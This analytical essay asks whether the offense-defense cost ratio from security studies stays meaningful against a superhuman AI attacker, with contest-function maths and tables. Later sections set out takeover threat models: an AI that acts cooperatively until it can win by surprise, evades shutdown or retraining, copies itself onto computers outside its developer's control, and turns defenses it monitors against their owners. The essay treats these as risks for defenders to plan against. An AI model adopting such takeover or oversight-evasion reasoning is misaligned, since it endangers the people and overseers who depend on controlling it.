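# Does the offense-defense balance still mean anything against a superhuman AI attacker?

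## What the offense-defense balance measures, and why a superhuman attacker strains it

In security studies, the field concerned with war and military power, the offense-defense balance describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given pair of opponents and a given goal. A mountain pass that a few hundred soldiers can hold against thousands favors defense, while an open plain, where whoever moves first can overrun the other side, favors offense. Scholars often express the balance as a cost ratio, the spending an attacker needs for success divided by the defender's spending, so a higher ratio favors the defender.

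Political scientists developed the concept of an offense-defense balance to explain wars between states, and writers on AI have since borrowed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders" and gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks against organizations with weak security, uses the term to mean how much each side must invest to win. In both works, people attack and defend using AI as a tool. The case is harder when the AI system is itself the attacker and far outmatches the humans who oppose it. Whether the balance is still informative in that case depends on what the concept was meant to do.

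### Jervis and the security dilemma

The classic text is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the political scientist Robert Jervis asks why states that would all be content to keep what they have still arm against one another and sometimes fight. Part of his answer is the security dilemma, which means that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This is rare inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but it happens constantly between countries. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a threat to Britain. Jervis thinks they were half right, and that they often overlooked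 how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Jervis argues that two states can both be secure when defending is easier than attacking, and more easily still when each can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. He divides the question of which side has the advantage into two. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait for the other side to attack.

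The relative cost of attack and defense governs arms races, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one dollar of defense offsets three dollars of attack, and that each side's forces can serve either purpose. If one state adds $90 million to its forces, its neighbor needs $30 million to offset the increase. The first state responds with $10 million, and the responses keep shrinking until the total levels off at about $135 million. If a defender must instead spend three dollars to offset each dollar of attack, the same $90 million provokes $270 million, then $810 million, and each later response is three times the last. Jervis concludes that states can probably avoid an arms race when defense has the advantage, provided that neither insists on an extravagant margin of safety.

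Whether it is better to strike first shapes how states behave in a crisis. If the first blow decides the war, a frightened state has reason to deliver it, even if it wanted no war. Jervis's main example is 1914. Bismarck's quick victories in the previous century had persuaded Europe's leaders that attackers had the advantage, so each side hurried to move before the other could mobilize. Trenches and machine guns then gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading.

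Twenty years later, Van Evera (1998) turned the idea into a general theory in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, predicting that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He listed ten ways easy conquest leads to war, including opportunistic expansion, faster arms races, greater secrecy and larger rewards for moving first. He also argued that merely believing conquest is easy creates the same dangers. One of his examples shows why the size of the advantage an attacker needs matters. Suppose a surprise strike turns a state's two-to-one inferiority into a two-to-one superiority. The strike achieves little if an attacker needs three-to-one odds to conquer, but it decides the war if 1.5-to-one odds are enough.

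Not everyone accepts the prediction. James Fearon, a political scientist, pointed out in 1995 that easy conquest also raises the risk of total defeat, which ought to make leaders more cautious. Van Evera grants the logic but finds very few leaders in the historical record who reasoned that way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the prediction more formally, with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both states still do best when defense has a strong advantage, but their welfare falls as offense gains ground and then rises again. These disputes are about how states behave when attack is easy or hard. They don't undermine the ratio as a measurement, which is the part writers on AI have adopted.

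Parts of the theory assume that the two sides are roughly equal, which matters a great deal for AI. Jervis writes that a strong enough defensive advantage would make aggression next to impossible if the states were "of roughly equal size". One of Van Evera's two proposed measures is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs to reach a given chance of conquest, which applies to aggressors of any size. Jervis also thought that small states could hold off large ones behind good fortifications, which he called the "great equalizer" of some periods. On his account, a defensive advantage can make up for a shortage of resources, but he gave no figure for how large a shortage.

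### Power, skill and the balance

The most careful attempt to separate these things is Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), which responded to complaints that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They defined it as a ratio of costs and treated it as one of three things that decide whether a state can carry out a military mission. The other two are power, meaning the attacker's total resources compared with the defender's, and skill, meaning how well a side turns its resources into the ability to attack or defend. They said a large enough difference in any one of the three can overwhelm the other two.

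The offense-defense balance works like a price. Suppose an attacker must spend three times what the defender spent to take a particular territory. Power is the attacker's budget, so a state with five times the defender's resources can pay that price and a state with twice the resources cannot, though the price is the same for both. Skill determines what each side gets for its money, and a badly trained garrison may waste the advantage its mountains gave it.

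The idea that the balance can be overwhelmed has been part of the theory since at least 1998, so it did not originate with people worried about AI. But AI could make the gap between the two sides much larger. Military planners are used to the problem of a state five times richer than its neighbor, but not to an opponent whose every hour of effort is worth a hundred human hours.

The balance also depends on who is fighting and over what, a point often lost in general discussions of AI. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, argues that no single balance holds for a whole field, though people who work on biological risks often call theirs "offense-dominant". In its example, an invader must spend three times as much as a mountainous country's defenders to take half the land, but only as much as they do to take all of it,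 because a small population cannot cover the whole territory. If changing only the goal can shift the ratio that much, an estimate for human hackers against a company's security staff is a poor guide to an autonomous AI system against the same staff.

### The superhuman attacker

A superhuman AI attacker is an AI system that pursues a goal against the resistance of human defenders, with far more resources, skill or both than they have. It only needs to be superior at what the attack requires. The defenders may also have AI. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* is about a contest between an AI capable of taking over and an equally capable defensive AI that does what its operators intend. Such a defender may narrow the gap enough for the older theory to apply. The hard case is when the defenders have no such AI, or only a much weaker one.

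A superhuman AI attacker can outmatch defenders in two ways. It can have far more resources, such as computers, money and copies of itself, while using each unit about as effectively as they do. Or it can have no more resources than the defenders but use them far more effectively, for example by finding in a day a flaw that a team of engineers would miss in a year.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superhuman intellect, which fit imperfectly into the division between resources and skill. As summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more of them improves it, which is mostly a matter of resources, but so does organizing them better, which looks like skill. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans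 in practice cannot do at all, which is plainly skill. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It is the hardest to classify because its advantage can be described equally truthfully as more working hours than its opponents have, which is a resource, or as more output from each hour, which is skill.

### Three ways the ratio could fail

Fifty soldiers hold a castle whose walls are so good that a besieger needs ten men for every defender. If a soldier costs the same on both sides, the cost ratio of attack to defense is ten. An army of 300 attacks and fails, because it needed 500. In this case the ratio accounts for the result, and the lord of the castle can also use it to plan his budget, since each defender he adds means the besieger needs ten more men.

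Suppose instead that the castle stands on a sheer rock, with its own well and endless grain, and that the besiegers have only ladders and battering rams. No number of men will take it, so the ratio is undefined, because its numerator, the spending the attacker needs to win, does not exist. Jervis considered barriers of this kind and thought real governments have to settle for much less. If such a barrier did exist against an AI, the AI's wealth would be of no use against it. Conversely, if a defender cannot buy safety at any price, the ratio is still defined. The attacker still has to spend something, and the ratio falls toward zero as the defender spends more to no effect.

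Next, 50,000 men attack the original castle, which takes 500 to capture. The ratio is still ten, as it was for the army of 300. Walls twice as good would raise the requirement to 1,000, and the attackers would still win. The ratio is swamped, meaning that it has a value, but one too small to affect the outcome. The same applies to Van Evera's surprise strike. Whether an attacker needs odds of 1.5 to one or three to one matters a great deal when the actual odds are near those figures, but not when they are a thousand to one. This is the obvious danger with an AI that has far more resources than its opponents.

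Finally, an army of twenty with aircraft bombs the castle into surrender in an afternoon, and it is no longer clear what the ratio was. Twenty attackers beat fifty defenders, so it may have been 0.4, and the castle favored offense all along. Or taking the castle still required the effort of 500 ordinary soldiers and each airman was worth 25 of them, so the ratio is still ten and the difference was skill. Or the count left out the factories and laboratories behind the aircraft, and the attacker had really spent more than any medieval king could, so the difference was power. The castle falls in all three cases, so it is possible to mislabel the ratio by attributing the attacker's superiority to the wrong one of the three. That danger is greatest with an AI whose advantage is skill.

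Writers on AI disagree, mostly without noticing, about whether a superhuman AI's technological superiority is part of the offense-defense balance. A footnote in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, an introductory article, calls the framework "less relevant" to a conflict between humanity and a hostile superhuman AI because the AI would have a large technological advantage. But Jervis thought technology and geography were the two main things that determined the balance, so on his account such an advantage would be a reason to recalculate the ratio rather than set it aside. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay on the same danger, treats the AI's superiority as part of the balance. It raises the concern that an AI might find a technology that gives it an *offensive* advantage for long enough to seize power permanently. Yet the essay's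 evidence is that powerful states have conquered weaker ones, which in Glaser and Kaufmann's terms is at least partly evidence about power rather than the balance.

It matters in practice whether an AI's advantage comes from having more resources or from using them more effectively. An AI might bring a thousand units of effort against defenders who have ten. If it simply has more resources, cutting them to a hundredth makes the two sides equal. If it has only ten units, each worth a hundred human ones, the defenders would have to cut it to a tenth of a unit to get the same result, and before the cut an inspector who looked only at its budget would see two evenly matched sides.

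## The cost ratio defined exactly

Sean Lynn-Jones gave the simplest definition of the cost ratio in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million in military forces to defeat a defending state that has invested $1 million, the offense-defense balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote this definition alongside the one that Glaser and Kaufmann proposed in 1998. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as Y/X, where X is what the defender has spent on its forces and Y is what an attacker must spend on forces that can take territory from it.

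In both definitions, the attacker's figure is the smallest sum that would have been enough, not what the attacker actually spent. For the castle that 50,000 men attacked when 500 would have been enough, it is the cost of the 500. This is easy to forget in cybersecurity, where people often have only actual budgets to compare. Heavy defensive spending is not necessarily a sign that offense has the advantage, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that some writers treat it as one. A bank may outspend the criminals who attack it because it has more to protect or because it is cautious, and neither reason shows how little a successful attack would cost. Minimum costs are also hard to estimate. In earlier work, Lohn and his colleagues collected cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million, though some of that spread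 presumably comes from grouping very different operations together.

### Rival definitions

Some scholars define the balance more broadly. Van Evera uses the term for the relative ease of aggression and of defense against it, and he counts alliances, military doctrine and the popularity of governments along with weapons and terrain. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) reports the main complaint about this approach, that so broad a concept confuses the balance with relative power. The complaint is stronger when the attacker is an AI. If the balance just means how easy conquest is, an AI with a thousand times its opponents' resources shifts it toward offense by definition, and we can't ask whether those resources make the balance irrelevant. Van Evera's two measures avoid this problem, since one compares opponents with similar resources and the other measures how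 large an advantage the attacker needs.

Van Evera's use of "offense dominant" can also mislead, because he means only that conquest is easier than usual. He thinks it is almost never easier to conquer than to defend. Military planners use a rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. By that standard a ratio of 1.5 is alarming, though the attacker still has to spend 50% more than the defender.

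Some people have tried to define the balance by types of weapon. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed. Lynn-Jones thinks weapons are often difficult to sort this way, although river-bridging equipment comes close to being purely offensive, because its main use is to get an attacking army across. Stephen Biddle looks instead at how armies use their forces, which makes skill part of the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann exclude skill by assuming that both sides make the best use of what they have.

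In cybersecurity, people use "balance" even more loosely. Lohn finds writers using it for money spent, damage done, a country's exposure to threats, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is possible or desirable. The cost ratio suits the problem of a superhuman attacker better than these meanings because it separates the cost of an attack from the attacker's budget.

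### Two hidden assumptions

Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition only works if the ratio is the same at every level of spending. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and there is no reason to expect that in general. Suppose an intruder has to spend $100,000 to find any way into a company's network, and then one more dollar for each dollar the company has spent on security. Against a company that has spent $100,000, the intruder needs $200,000, a ratio of 2. Against a company that has spent $1 million, the intruder needs $1.1 million, a ratio of 1.1. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by fixing the defender's spending before asking how much the attacker must spend. Their balance is therefore a function of the defender's spending, although Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Glaser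 and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this.

The other assumption, common to both definitions, is that an attack either succeeds or fails and that the amounts spent determine which. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this as a useful simplification for some purposes, but think it poorly suits, for example, a campaign of cyberattacks on another country's infrastructure, which may partly succeed and whose results nobody can predict with certainty.

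Lynn-Jones loosened both assumptions himself in 2001, when he described a way to measure the balance. Each year the US Army would stage mock battles at its training center in the California desert. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons and troops, at current prices. The attacking commander would get increasing sums until the attackers reached a set win rate, which could be 70, 90 or 100 percent but had to stay the same from year to year. Lynn-Jones suggested running the exercise with forces of different sizes to see whether the result changed. He left out nuclear weapons because they might give the defender an absolute advantage, which would leave no ratio to report. He said the result should really be called the "defense-offense balance", since a high number means a strong defense.

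### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a function, F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. Economists call such formulas contest success functions and use them to study competition as well as war. If success is a yes or no outcome, F is the probability of winning. Success can also be a quantity, such as the area or economic value of the land captured.

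Once a target level of success is chosen, the cost ratio can be calculated from this function. Garfinkel and Dafoe call their version *ratio-for-success*. For a given defensive investment D, they find the smallest attacker investment A that gives the chosen level of expected success, then divide D by A. A larger number therefore means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. The figures here divide A by D instead.

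Conversely, their other measure, *success-from-a-ratio*, fixes how much one side invests relative to the other and gives the success the attacker can expect. Van Evera's question about an aggressor's chances against a state with comparable resources is the case where both sides invest equally. When the attacker is a superhuman AI, this is often the more natural question, since people may have a rough idea of how far the AI outmatches them and want to know what chance they have.

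The best-known contest success function is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In its basic form, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the attacker's chance is A/(A + D). If the defender has an advantage that makes each of its dollars count three times, the attacker's chance becomes A/(A + 3D). The attacker then wins a quarter of the time with equal spending and about 77 percent of the time with ten times the defender's spending. Squaring both terms, to give A²/(A² + (3D)²), makes the contest more decisive, because any advantage in effort then produces a larger advantage in the chance of winning. In both contests, the cost ratio depends heavily on the chance of success the attacker wants.

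| Attacker's chance of success | Cost ratio, basic contest | Cost ratio, more decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 27 | 9 |
| 99% | 297 | 30 |

As the terms are raised to higher powers, all the entries approach 3. An attacker then almost always wins if it spends slightly more than three times as much as the defender, and almost always loses if it spends slightly less. This is the situation Lynn-Jones described in 1995.

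The choice of threshold matters more for AI than for ordinary wars. A government deciding whether to invade a neighbor wants good odds, so 50 or 90 percent is a reasonable threshold. People worried about losing control of the world to an AI care about much smaller chances. In the basic contest, an attacker must spend 297 times as much as the defender to have a 99 percent chance of winning, but only three cents for every dollar of defense to have a 1 percent chance. A cost ratio for an AI takeover is therefore ambiguous unless the threshold is given.

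Garfinkel and Dafoe list three ways to measure an investment: the resources a side uses, the military capabilities it obtains, and the utility it gives up. Dollars are the easiest to count, and they can be applied even to an AI that runs on stolen computers and has no bank account, by pricing what it uses at the rate anyone else would pay. The utility given up is often the most relevant measure for predicting behavior, but for an AI it is nearly impossible to estimate without knowing the AI's goals and what else it could do with the same computers. If the computers would otherwise stand idle, the AI may give up almost no utility by launching an attack that would be expensive for a human gang, although the attack's cost in resources is unchanged.

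### Average and marginal ratios

Lynn-Jones's 3:1 is an average ratio, since it compares everything the attacker must spend with everything the defender has spent. A marginal ratio compares only the next increment of spending on each side. Jervis asks about the marginal ratio when he asks whether, in an arms race, a dollar of defense offsets more or less than a dollar of new offense.

If an intruder needs $100,000 plus one dollar for each dollar a company spends on security, the average ratio falls from 2 to 1.1 as the company raises its spending from $100,000 to $1 million, but the marginal ratio is 1 throughout. A company that relied on the average of 2 would expect its next dollar to add two dollars to the intruder's costs, when it would add only one. The average ratio is useful for predicting whether an attacker with a given budget can succeed, and the marginal ratio for deciding whether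 further spending on defense is worthwhile.

Missile defense planners use a marginal ratio called the cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's cost of getting one more warhead through divided by the defender's cost of offsetting the extra missile. For most of the Cold War, it strongly favored the attacker. A missile could be aimed at any target, so countering one more missile might require new interceptors at several bases. The defender's position became much worse once one missile could carry several independently aimed warheads, because each new missile could then require dozens of new interceptors. If a missile and an interceptor cost the same and it takes 24 interceptors to offset one missile, the cost-exchange ratio is 1/24, or about 0.04. The United States and the Soviet Union had this arithmetic in mind when they agreed to limit missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

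*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models cybersecurity as a Tullock contest, in which the probability of a breach depends on how much AI the attacker and the defender each choose to deploy. Bono's "arms race ratio" is the amount by which one more unit of the attacker's AI raises that probability, divided by the amount by which one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Above 1, the attacker's next unit changes the probability more than the defender's does. The cost ratio moves in the opposite direction. If a unit costs both sides the same, the attacker's marginal cost of offsetting one dollar of defense is one divided by the arms race ratio, so an arms race ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a marginal cost ratio of 2.

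In the model, the attacker's AI has two effects. It makes attacks stronger, whatever the defender does, and it makes the defender's own AI less effective, for instance by finding ways to evade detection. As an invented example, suppose the defender's first unit of AI is twice as effective as the attacker's, and the attacker has not yet deployed any. The arms race ratio is then 0.5 when the defender has no AI either, 1 when it has half a unit, and 1.5 when it has one unit. Additional spending by the defender still lowers the probability of a breach, but it also gives the attacker more to undermine, so the defender's initial advantage disappears as it spends.

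Bono derives this from assumptions about how AI attackers behave rather than estimating the values from real attacks, so the model cannot show where the ratio stands today. He also calls it a "local diagnostic", meaning it describes the next unit at a given point and does not by itself determine how the arms race ends. It is still a useful warning against extrapolation. If a security team finds that its first million dollars works very well against AI-assisted hackers, it can't assume that the hundredth million will work as well against an AI that adapts to whatever the team deploys.

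### What an AI attacker does to the specifications

Glaser and Kaufmann knew that Y/X has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success and for whom. They therefore defined it for a given acceptable cost of fighting, a particular goal of the attacker's, the final outcome of a war rather than its battles, and a named pair of opponents. These are usually easy to specify for two neighboring states, but an AI attacker complicates each of them.

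**Acceptable cost of fighting.** A larger army usually wins with fewer casualties, so a general who will accept heavy losses might attack with 30,000 men where one who must keep losses low would insist on 100,000. The cost ratio is more than three times higher for the second general, even though the defender's forces are the same. A state's limit on losses depends on the value of soldiers' lives and on what the public will tolerate.

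An AI that loses a thousand running copies of itself can start another thousand from a stored file, using some computing time, so it may press an attack with a much lower chance of winning than a human army would accept. But a failed attack could reveal its intentions and lead people to shut it down or retrain it, and then it would lose every future chance of getting what it wants, like a dictator who will fall if he loses a war. Such an AI might be indifferent to losses during an attack yet refuse to begin one until it was almost certain to win. In the basic contest, raising the required chance of winning from 50 to 99 percent multiplies the necessary spending by about a hundred. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway, however, has little to lose by failing and may accept poor odds. Defenders who don't know which sort of AI they face can't choose the required chance of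 winning, which can change the ratio far more than any plausible improvement in their defenses.

The cost ratio depends on the attacker's goal. Glaser and Kaufmann were writing about the conquest of territory. An AI might want to copy itself to computers its developer does not control, keep those copies running while people search for them, or replace human control of the world altogether. For the first goal, the relevant defensive spending is mostly the developer's security budget. For the last, it includes armies, police forces and much else that nobody bought with AI in mind.

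Replacing human control is more ambitious than taking a province, because a state that seizes a province already has a working economy at home. After winning, an AI would need electricity, chips and repairs, either from people willing to keep supplying them or from machines that could do the work. All of that belongs in Y. Glaser and Kaufmann also count nationalism, since a population that resists its conquerors makes territory harder to take. People might resist an AI ruler more fiercely than a foreign one, or less fiercely if the AI took power gradually and life seemed to go on as before.

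Destruction is a separate goal from conquest, and it may take far fewer resources. Lynn-Jones describes nuclear weapons as the nearest thing to complete defensive dominance, because even a weak state can deter a strong one from conquering it by threatening to destroy it in return. But this advantage exists only because destroying cities is easy and stopping the missiles is hard. The ratio is therefore very high for conquering a nuclear-armed state and very low for devastating one. An AI that neither needs people nor fears retaliation would face the low ratio.

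An attacker can succeed in most individual attacks and still lose the overall conflict. Evidence about AI and cyberattacks tends to concern the attacks themselves, such as whether a system can break into a particular network and how much that costs. Lohn counts disaster-recovery organizations as part of cyber defense because they help victims restore what an attack has damaged. A company that can rebuild its systems within a day may suffer frequent intrusions and never lose control of anything important. The cost ratio for breaking in may be very low while the ratio for keeping control is high, and only the second is very informative about takeover.

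The distinction can also work in the attacker's favor. In the basic contest, an attacker that wants a 95 percent chance of success from a single attempt must spend 57 times as much as the defender. If it instead makes 300 small attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success and each costing three cents per dollar of defense, it again has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but spends only about nine times as much as the defender. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the defender learns nothing from the failures, and that one success is enough. Those conditions might hold for an AI probing thousands of badly monitored networks, but not for an AI whose developer switches it off after its first failure.

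Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance for one named attacker and one named defender. Since either side may attack, each pair has two ratios, which they combine in what they call the compound balance. When one side is an AI, "humanity" is a poor choice for the other, because humanity does not have one budget or one plan. Lohn points out that even a single target and its defender are often different organizations. A hospital under attack may depend on one firm for antivirus software, on another to keep its website running, and on a government agency for warnings, so the hospital's own security budget is only part of the defensive spending that protects it.

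Whether these defenders act together can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose ten countries each spend $100 billion on defense, and an AI must spend twice what a defender spends to defeat it. If the ten fight as one, the AI needs $2 trillion. If it can defeat them one at a time without losing any of its own forces, $200 billion is enough for all ten, a fifth of their combined spending. It would need even less at the start if it could use what it captured. Glaser and Kaufmann include this effect in the balance and call it cumulativity, the extent to which captured resources help the attacker continue its conquest. Captured factories may take years to restart, but an AI that takes over a data center can use it to run more copies of itself almost at once.

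Van Evera counts alliances as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann leave them out. An analyst using Glaser and Kaufmann's definition has to decide in advance whether the ten countries count as one defender or ten. It makes sense to treat humanity as one defender when the AI must beat everyone at once to reach its goal and people pool their defenses. Otherwise it is better to name the government, company or laboratory that the AI would have to defeat first.

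### First-move advantage

Jervis included the benefit of striking first in the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann excluded it, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them, because the forces an attacker needs and the advantage it gains by moving first are different quantities, and a single number combining them would measure neither.

Suppose a defender has spent $100 million and the cost ratio is 3, so an attacker that gives fair warning needs $300 million. If a surprise attack catches four-fifths of the defender's forces out of action, only $20 million worth can fight back, and the attacker needs $60 million. On Glaser and Kaufmann's approach, the balance is still 3, and surprise has cut the amount the attacker must spend to a fifth. Predicting the result requires both the ratio and the share of forces that can still fight. The two also interact, as in Van Evera's example of a surprise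 strike. An attacker with $100 million wins by surprise if the ratio is 3 but loses if it is 10, because it then needs $200 million even with surprise.

Surprise matters a great deal in many AI takeover scenarios. The AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and acts only when it expects to win, so its targets may not know they have an opponent. They may have spent a great deal on security against criminals and foreign states without preparing at all for an attack from a system they trust, which may even operate some of their defenses. If $30 million of the defender's $100 million pays for monitoring done by the AI itself, that money buys no protection once the AI turns against them, and some of it may help the attack.

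So a high cost ratio gives less protection against a trusted AI than against an openly hostile state, even if the ratio is accurate. The defender can reduce this weakness without changing the ratio by keeping more of its forces ready and by not relying on a single AI system to watch itself. In the example, if a surprise attack disabled only two-fifths of the defender's forces, the attacker would need $180 million instead of $60 million.

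## Superior resources: what happens when the attacker can outspend any ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann measure an attacker's prospects by dividing its power, meaning its resources relative to the defender's, by the offense-defense balance. The result is how many times over the attacker could pay for a successful attack if the defender committed all its resources. If the result is below 1, the attacker can't afford a successful attack.

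Suppose the balance is 3, so an attacker needs more than three times the defender's resources to win. An attacker with the same resources as the defender fails, while attackers with 10 or 1,000 times as much succeed. If the defenders double the balance to 6, all three outcomes stay the same. The improvement would save only a defender whose attacker had between three and six times its resources. To stop the attacker with 1,000 times the resources, the defenders would need a balance above 1,000.

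Glaser and Kaufmann concede that a much wealthier attacker can overcome even a large defensive advantage, but they still exclude power from the offense-defense balance. If they included it, the balance would measure who wins instead of how easy it is to attack, and a government that saw it fall could not tell whether to build fortifications or look for allies. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* similarly defines the balance to include technology, doctrine, geography, nationalism and defenders' fear of massacre, but not the quantity of arms on each side.

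Separating the offense-defense balance from the attacker's resources is useful even when those resources far exceed what the balance requires. At a balance of 3, an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. An AI with 1,000 times a country's resources would need to use 0.3 percent of them at a balance of 3 and 0.6 percent at a balance of 6, a trivial difference. But if the same AI had to defeat 200 equally strong countries at once, it would have only five times their combined resources, and doubling the balance from 3 to 6 would stop it.

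Power also measures total resources, and an attacker can rarely use all of them in one attack. An AI might have a thousand times a country's computing power but fewer soldiers, ships and factories. If it could use only 0.2 percent of its resources, its effective power would be 2, and it could not overcome a balance of 3 until it had bought or built what it lacked.

Conversely, a lopsided balance can outweigh superior resources. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some uses of AI may favor offense so much that defenders struggle even with better models or more of them. For example, a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker model. If the cost ratio for such an attack were 0.001, an attacker with a hundredth of the defenders' resources could pay for it ten times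 over.

### How the chance of winning changes

The quotient only separates attackers who can afford to win from those who can't. A contest success function gives each attacker a probability. The two Tullock contests in the previous section are cases of a general formula,

p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + θDᵐ),

where p is the attacker's chance of winning, A and D are the two sides' investments, θ (theta) is the defender's advantage, and m sets how decisive the contest is. When m is 1, θ equals the cost ratio at even odds. For other values of m, that cost ratio is the m-th root of θ, so a cost ratio of 3 in the more decisive contest, with m at 2, corresponds to a θ of 9. Economists call this the ratio form, because only the ratio of A to D matters. Multiplying both investments by a million leaves the odds unchanged.

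*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys ways to derive formulas of this kind. In one derivation, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random luck factor, and the better performance wins. If luck follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, this gives the ratio form with m = 1. They describe the exponent m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the outcome is almost random.

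The same formula applies to a race to find a software flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who search for the same weakness in an AI system, the attacker to exploit it and the defender to repair it. Their search times are random, and the attacker's chance of finding the weakness first is its search rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the attacker needs ten days on average and the defender needs thirty, the attacker wins 75 percent of the time. If the attacker puts ten times as much effort into the search, its average falls to one day and its chance of winning rises to 97 percent.

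The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The attacker's odds are (A/D)ᵐ/θ, and their logarithm is

m·ln(A/D) − ln θ.

Power and the balance are now separate terms, one added and one subtracted, so doubling θ halves the attacker's odds however rich the attacker is. The effect on the attacker's probability of winning, p, does depend on wealth. A small proportional increase in θ lowers p by that proportion times p(1 − p), which is largest when the contest is even and approaches zero as either side becomes certain to win. The figures below are for the basic contest, with m = 1.

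| Attacker's investment per unit of defense | Attacker's chance, θ = 3 | Attacker's chance, θ = 6 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 11 |
| 10 | 77% | 63% | 14 |
| 100 | 97.1% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 0.3 |

Improving the offense-defense balance helps most when the attacker's advantage in resources is about as large as the balance can offset, because the contest is then nearly even. *Increased Compute Efficiency* makes a related point about fields where AI models approach the best possible performance. Neither side can then count on having a much better model, so whether the technology favors attack or defense may decide the outcome.

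Extra arms lose their effect in the same way. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, when two states are equally armed, additional weapons raise a state's chance of victory most when neither attack nor defense has the advantage, and less as the balance moves to either extreme. In the ratio form, doubling the cost ratio has the same effect as doubling the defender's spending or halving the attacker's. If raising the balance from 3 to 6 makes no practical difference against an attacker with a thousand times the resources, then neither does raising the defense budget from $1 billion to $2 billion. Extreme asymmetry therefore can't be a reason to neglect the balance while increasing the budget.

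Marginal ratios hide all of this. Bono notes that the expression for his arms race ratio is the same whether a breach is likely or unlikely, because the term that shrinks near certainty is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The basic contest has the same property. When the attacker outspends the defender 1,000 to 1, the defender's next dollar changes the probability of a breach a thousand times as much as the attacker's, but doubling the whole defense budget lowers that probability by only 0.3 percentage points.

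Those 0.3 percentage points still double the defender's chance of survival, from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent. If defeat meant the death of everyone on Earth, the improvement would save about 24 million lives in expectation. So even if a superhuman attacker can make the ratio nearly useless for predicting the winner, defenders have good reason to improve it.

The 0.3 percent estimate depends almost entirely on m. At 1,000 to 1 with a cost ratio of 3, the defender's chance is about 5 percent if m is 0.5 and less than one in 100,000 if m is 2. No plausible improvement in the offense-defense balance would change the odds as much. Jia and his colleagues interpret m as a measure of noise, which suggests how to estimate it. A single gamble leaves room for luck, while a long campaign of many separate engagements tends to average luck out, just as a league season identifies the best team more reliably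 than a single match. An AI that had to win many contests in a row would face worse odds than its average opponent suggests if the contests were close, but hardly worse if it dominated each of them.

### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

The ratio form has a well-known alternative. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed that the chance of winning might depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In this difference form, the logarithm of the attacker's odds is k(A − D), where the constant k sets how much each additional unit of effort counts. The two forms give very different chances of winning for the same forces, as the following figures show. These figures are calculated with no inherent advantage for either side and with k set to 0.04, one of Hirshleifer's own values.

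| Attacker's forces against defender's | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 1 | 91% | 59% |
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 52% | 98% |

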